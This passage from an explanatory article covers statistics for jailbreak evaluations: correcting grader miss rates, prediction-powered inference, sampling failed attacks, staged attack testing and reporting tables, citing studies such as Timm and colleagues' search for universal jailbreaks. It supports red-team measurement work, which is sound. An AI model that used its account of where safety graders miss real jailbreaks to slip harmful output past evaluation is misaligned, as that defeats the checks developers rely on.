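*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a case with 500 patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients with biopsies, the scan's true positive rate (TPR) is 50 / 55, or 91%. Correcting for the patients without biopsies lowers it to 57%. If only one of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, the corrected TPR would be 87%, and if none did, 100%. In simulations with 5,000 people and a 10% biopsy rate, the corrected AUROC was about as imprecise as one from a study of 100 people who all had biopsies. Even a correct formula therefore doesn't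 help much when the sample contains hardly any cancers that the scan missed.

The correction also assumes that only the test result affects who gets a biopsy. A jailbreak team can guarantee this by drawing its samples at random, which doctors usually can't do. But if labellers pick unflagged outputs that look suspicious, the 1% will be too high. The team can instead put suspicious outputs in their own stratum and sample more of them.

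### When researchers leave out the weights

Timm and colleagues labelled 600 outputs to check their grader. They chose 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which jailbreaks often broke, and balanced these between flagged and unflagged outputs. They drew the other 200 at random from two models that jailbreaks rarely broke. They report that the grader missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks (58 of 246 in the raw counts).

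All 246 real jailbreaks came from the balanced sample. Its final labels imply that about 97% of the flagged outputs and 28% of the unflagged ones were real jailbreaks. If the grader flagged about half of all outputs from these two models, the miss rate of 23.6% is close to the true rate. If it flagged a tenth of them and the two percentages still held, the true miss rate would be 72%. Weighting the two groups by their shares in the full run would correct the estimate.

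The researchers then had people relabel the 84 outputs on which the grader and the first human label disagreed. The reviewers couldn't see the earlier verdicts, and they sided with the grader in 18 cases. Agreement rose from 86% to 89%, but it couldn't have fallen, because nobody reviewed the 516 outputs on which the grader and the labeller agreed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend labelling disagreements together with a representative sample of all responses.

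Missed successes can greatly affect results when a study uses a pass mark. In biology, the grader missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score 67% on average and would reach the 75% needed to count as universal only about 8% of the time. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology on Grok 4.3. The random search found no universal biology jailbreaks on any of the four models in the final comparison, but the grader's misses are still a reason not to treat that as proof of strong defences. Timm and colleagues say there may be more jailbreaks than their grader found.

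### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large set of machine verdicts with a small set of human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that graders are biased and correcting for it statistically. With 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

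PPI estimate = grader's rate on all outputs − average of (grader's verdict − human label) on the labelled outputs.

Suppose people label 600 random outputs from the 10,000. Of these 600, the grader flagged 36 and people label 24 harmful. The grader's rate is therefore 2 points too high, and the estimate is 6% − 2% = 4%.

Plain PPI can do worse than ignoring the grader. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a number that it estimates from the data, close to 0 for a useless grader and close to 1 for an accurate one. The next table uses the rates from the two-phase example. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate:

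| Use of 600 human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, grader ignored | 0.79 points |
| Random sample, PPI | 0.84 points |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 0.65 points |
| 300 flagged and 300 unflagged outputs | 0.57 points |
| 150 flagged and 450 unflagged outputs | 0.50 points |

The team would need nearly 1,200 labels from a random sample alone to match the 300-and-300 design. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, when verdicts are yes-or-no and the outputs to label are chosen at random, PPI++ with the best choice of multiplier is as precise in large samples as any standard method can be. It also derives an estimator that reaches the same precision by weighting the human-labeled success rates among flagged and unflagged outputs, the same calculation as in the two-phase example.

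The paper tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses, with human labels for a random tenth of each dataset, or 40 to 50 comparisons. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects an ASR using the grader's TPR and FPR, gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost useless.

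The Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage when the labels come from a different experiment. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that PPI becomes biased if the success rate differs between the labelled outputs and the new ones, while Rogan–Gladen remains valid if the grader's TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose the team reuses its 600 labels from the two-phase example on a new model with a true success rate of 0.5%, and the grader flags about 3.5% of outputs. Reusing the old percentages for flagged and unflagged outputs would give 2.7%, PPI 1.4%, and Rogan–Gladen the correct 0.5%. But if the team's estimate of the FPR were half a percentage point too high, Rogan–Gladen would give a negative rate. Labelling outputs from the new model avoids both problems.

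Correction doesn't always improve the estimate. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the same paper found that none of seven graders was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to be more precise than one from the human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI does poorly with very few labels, and its software doesn't report results with fewer than 15. The minimum should be much higher for jailbreaks, because at a success rate of 4%, 15 random outputs contain fewer than one success on average.

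### How many failures are enough

Researchers who have too many failures to label or rerun can take a random sample of them. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on its own size, so a sample of 300 failures is almost as informative about nine million as about 9,000. If a sample of *n* contains no successes, the success rate in the whole group is below about 3 / *n* with 95% confidence (the rule of three).

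| Question about the failures | Random sample needed |
|---|---|
| How often does the detector flag them, to within 6 points? | About 300 |
| Is the rate of hidden successes below 1%? | About 300, if none turn up |
| Is it below 0.1%? | About 3,000, if none turn up |
| Is it below 0.001%? | About 300,000, if none turn up |

In the Arena competition, contestants never submitted about 204,000 of their chats for grading. If the organisers had read 300 of these at random and found no successes, they would have missed at most about 2,000 successes, compared with the 8,648 they recorded. Finding none in 3,000 would have lowered that limit to about 200. A few days of labelling could have shown whether they had recorded nearly all the successes.

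A small sample can't rule out very rare successes. If one failed attack in 100,000 works against a new defence, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss such attacks, but an attacker who makes a million attempts will find about ten. A directed search is better for showing that these attacks exist, though it won't show how common they are.

Testing in stages can also reduce the number of attempts. Timm and colleagues first tried each of their 1,500 attacks on 40 of 360 requests, which took 60,000 attempts per model instead of 540,000. Attacks that worked on at least four of the eight requests in an area moved on to 24 new ones there, and those that passed this second stage moved on to all 72 in that area. If results on different requests were independent, an attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first stage only 3% of the time. The final 72 include the 32 already used to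 select the attacks, so the final scores may be slightly too high. Scoring the attacks separately on the other 40 would avoid this.

None of the 1,000 random attacks passed every stage for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of attacks in that pool would pass. Timm and colleagues use the same rule to estimate that an attacker searching at random would have to spend at least $14,200 per area to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That limit doesn't apply to attacks outside the pool, such as those that adapt to the model's responses.

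### Safeguards for teams that have to filter

Some teams will still need to test a defence on successful attacks only, because of cost or because they inherited the file. Four precautions remove much of the avoidable error:

- Select and score on separate runs. The response that got an attack into the set shouldn't count towards its score, because it may have been lucky.
- Use different graders to select and to score. In the earlier example of 185 saved attacks, 95 were false successes. If those responses came up again, a second grader with a 5% FPR and unrelated errors would reject about 90 of them.
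- Rerun the undefended model as a control, with the same number of attempts as the defended one.
- Publish the number of attempts at every stage, from the first attack tried to the last one kept.

Two different graders may still make the same mistakes. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment, the ASR over requests rose only modestly if the grader also picked the response, instead of leaving that to the scoring model. The two models had the same kind of training on similar data, so we can't infer much from this about what an independent grader would have found. Graders also differ in how they define success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* notes, so a second one might reject attacks that met the original definition. The team should therefore write down one criterion and have people check a sample of the graders' disagreements.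 Collecting several flagged outputs per request also helps, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends.

None of these precautions can reveal attacks that work only with the defence in place. A team that still has its failed attacks can look for such cases by adding a random sample of a few hundred failures to the test.

Good records make later corrections possible. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logs from earlier studies lacked the necessary detail. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, retries and outputs that the grader couldn't interpret. A paper can summarise the essentials in a short table. The entries here are for the invented study of 10,000 attempts, with a few details added:

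| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | 200 harmful requests, ten attack methods, one source model |
| Attempts | Five per request and method, 10,000 in total, no early stopping |
| Result without the defence | 1,000 marked successful, 9,000 marked failed |
| Selection | 200 random successes and 200 random failures |
| Rerun without the defence | 140 and 7 succeed |
| Rerun with the defence | 40 and 7 succeed |
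| Graders | Grader A for selection, grader B for the reruns |
| Human labels | 150 flagged and 450 unflagged outputs, chosen at random |
| Weights | 10% for former successes, 90% for former failures |
| Ordinary requests | 20 false alarms in 10,000 |

A team can publish all of this without releasing any attacks. Maple and colleagues withhold their attacks but keep the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review.
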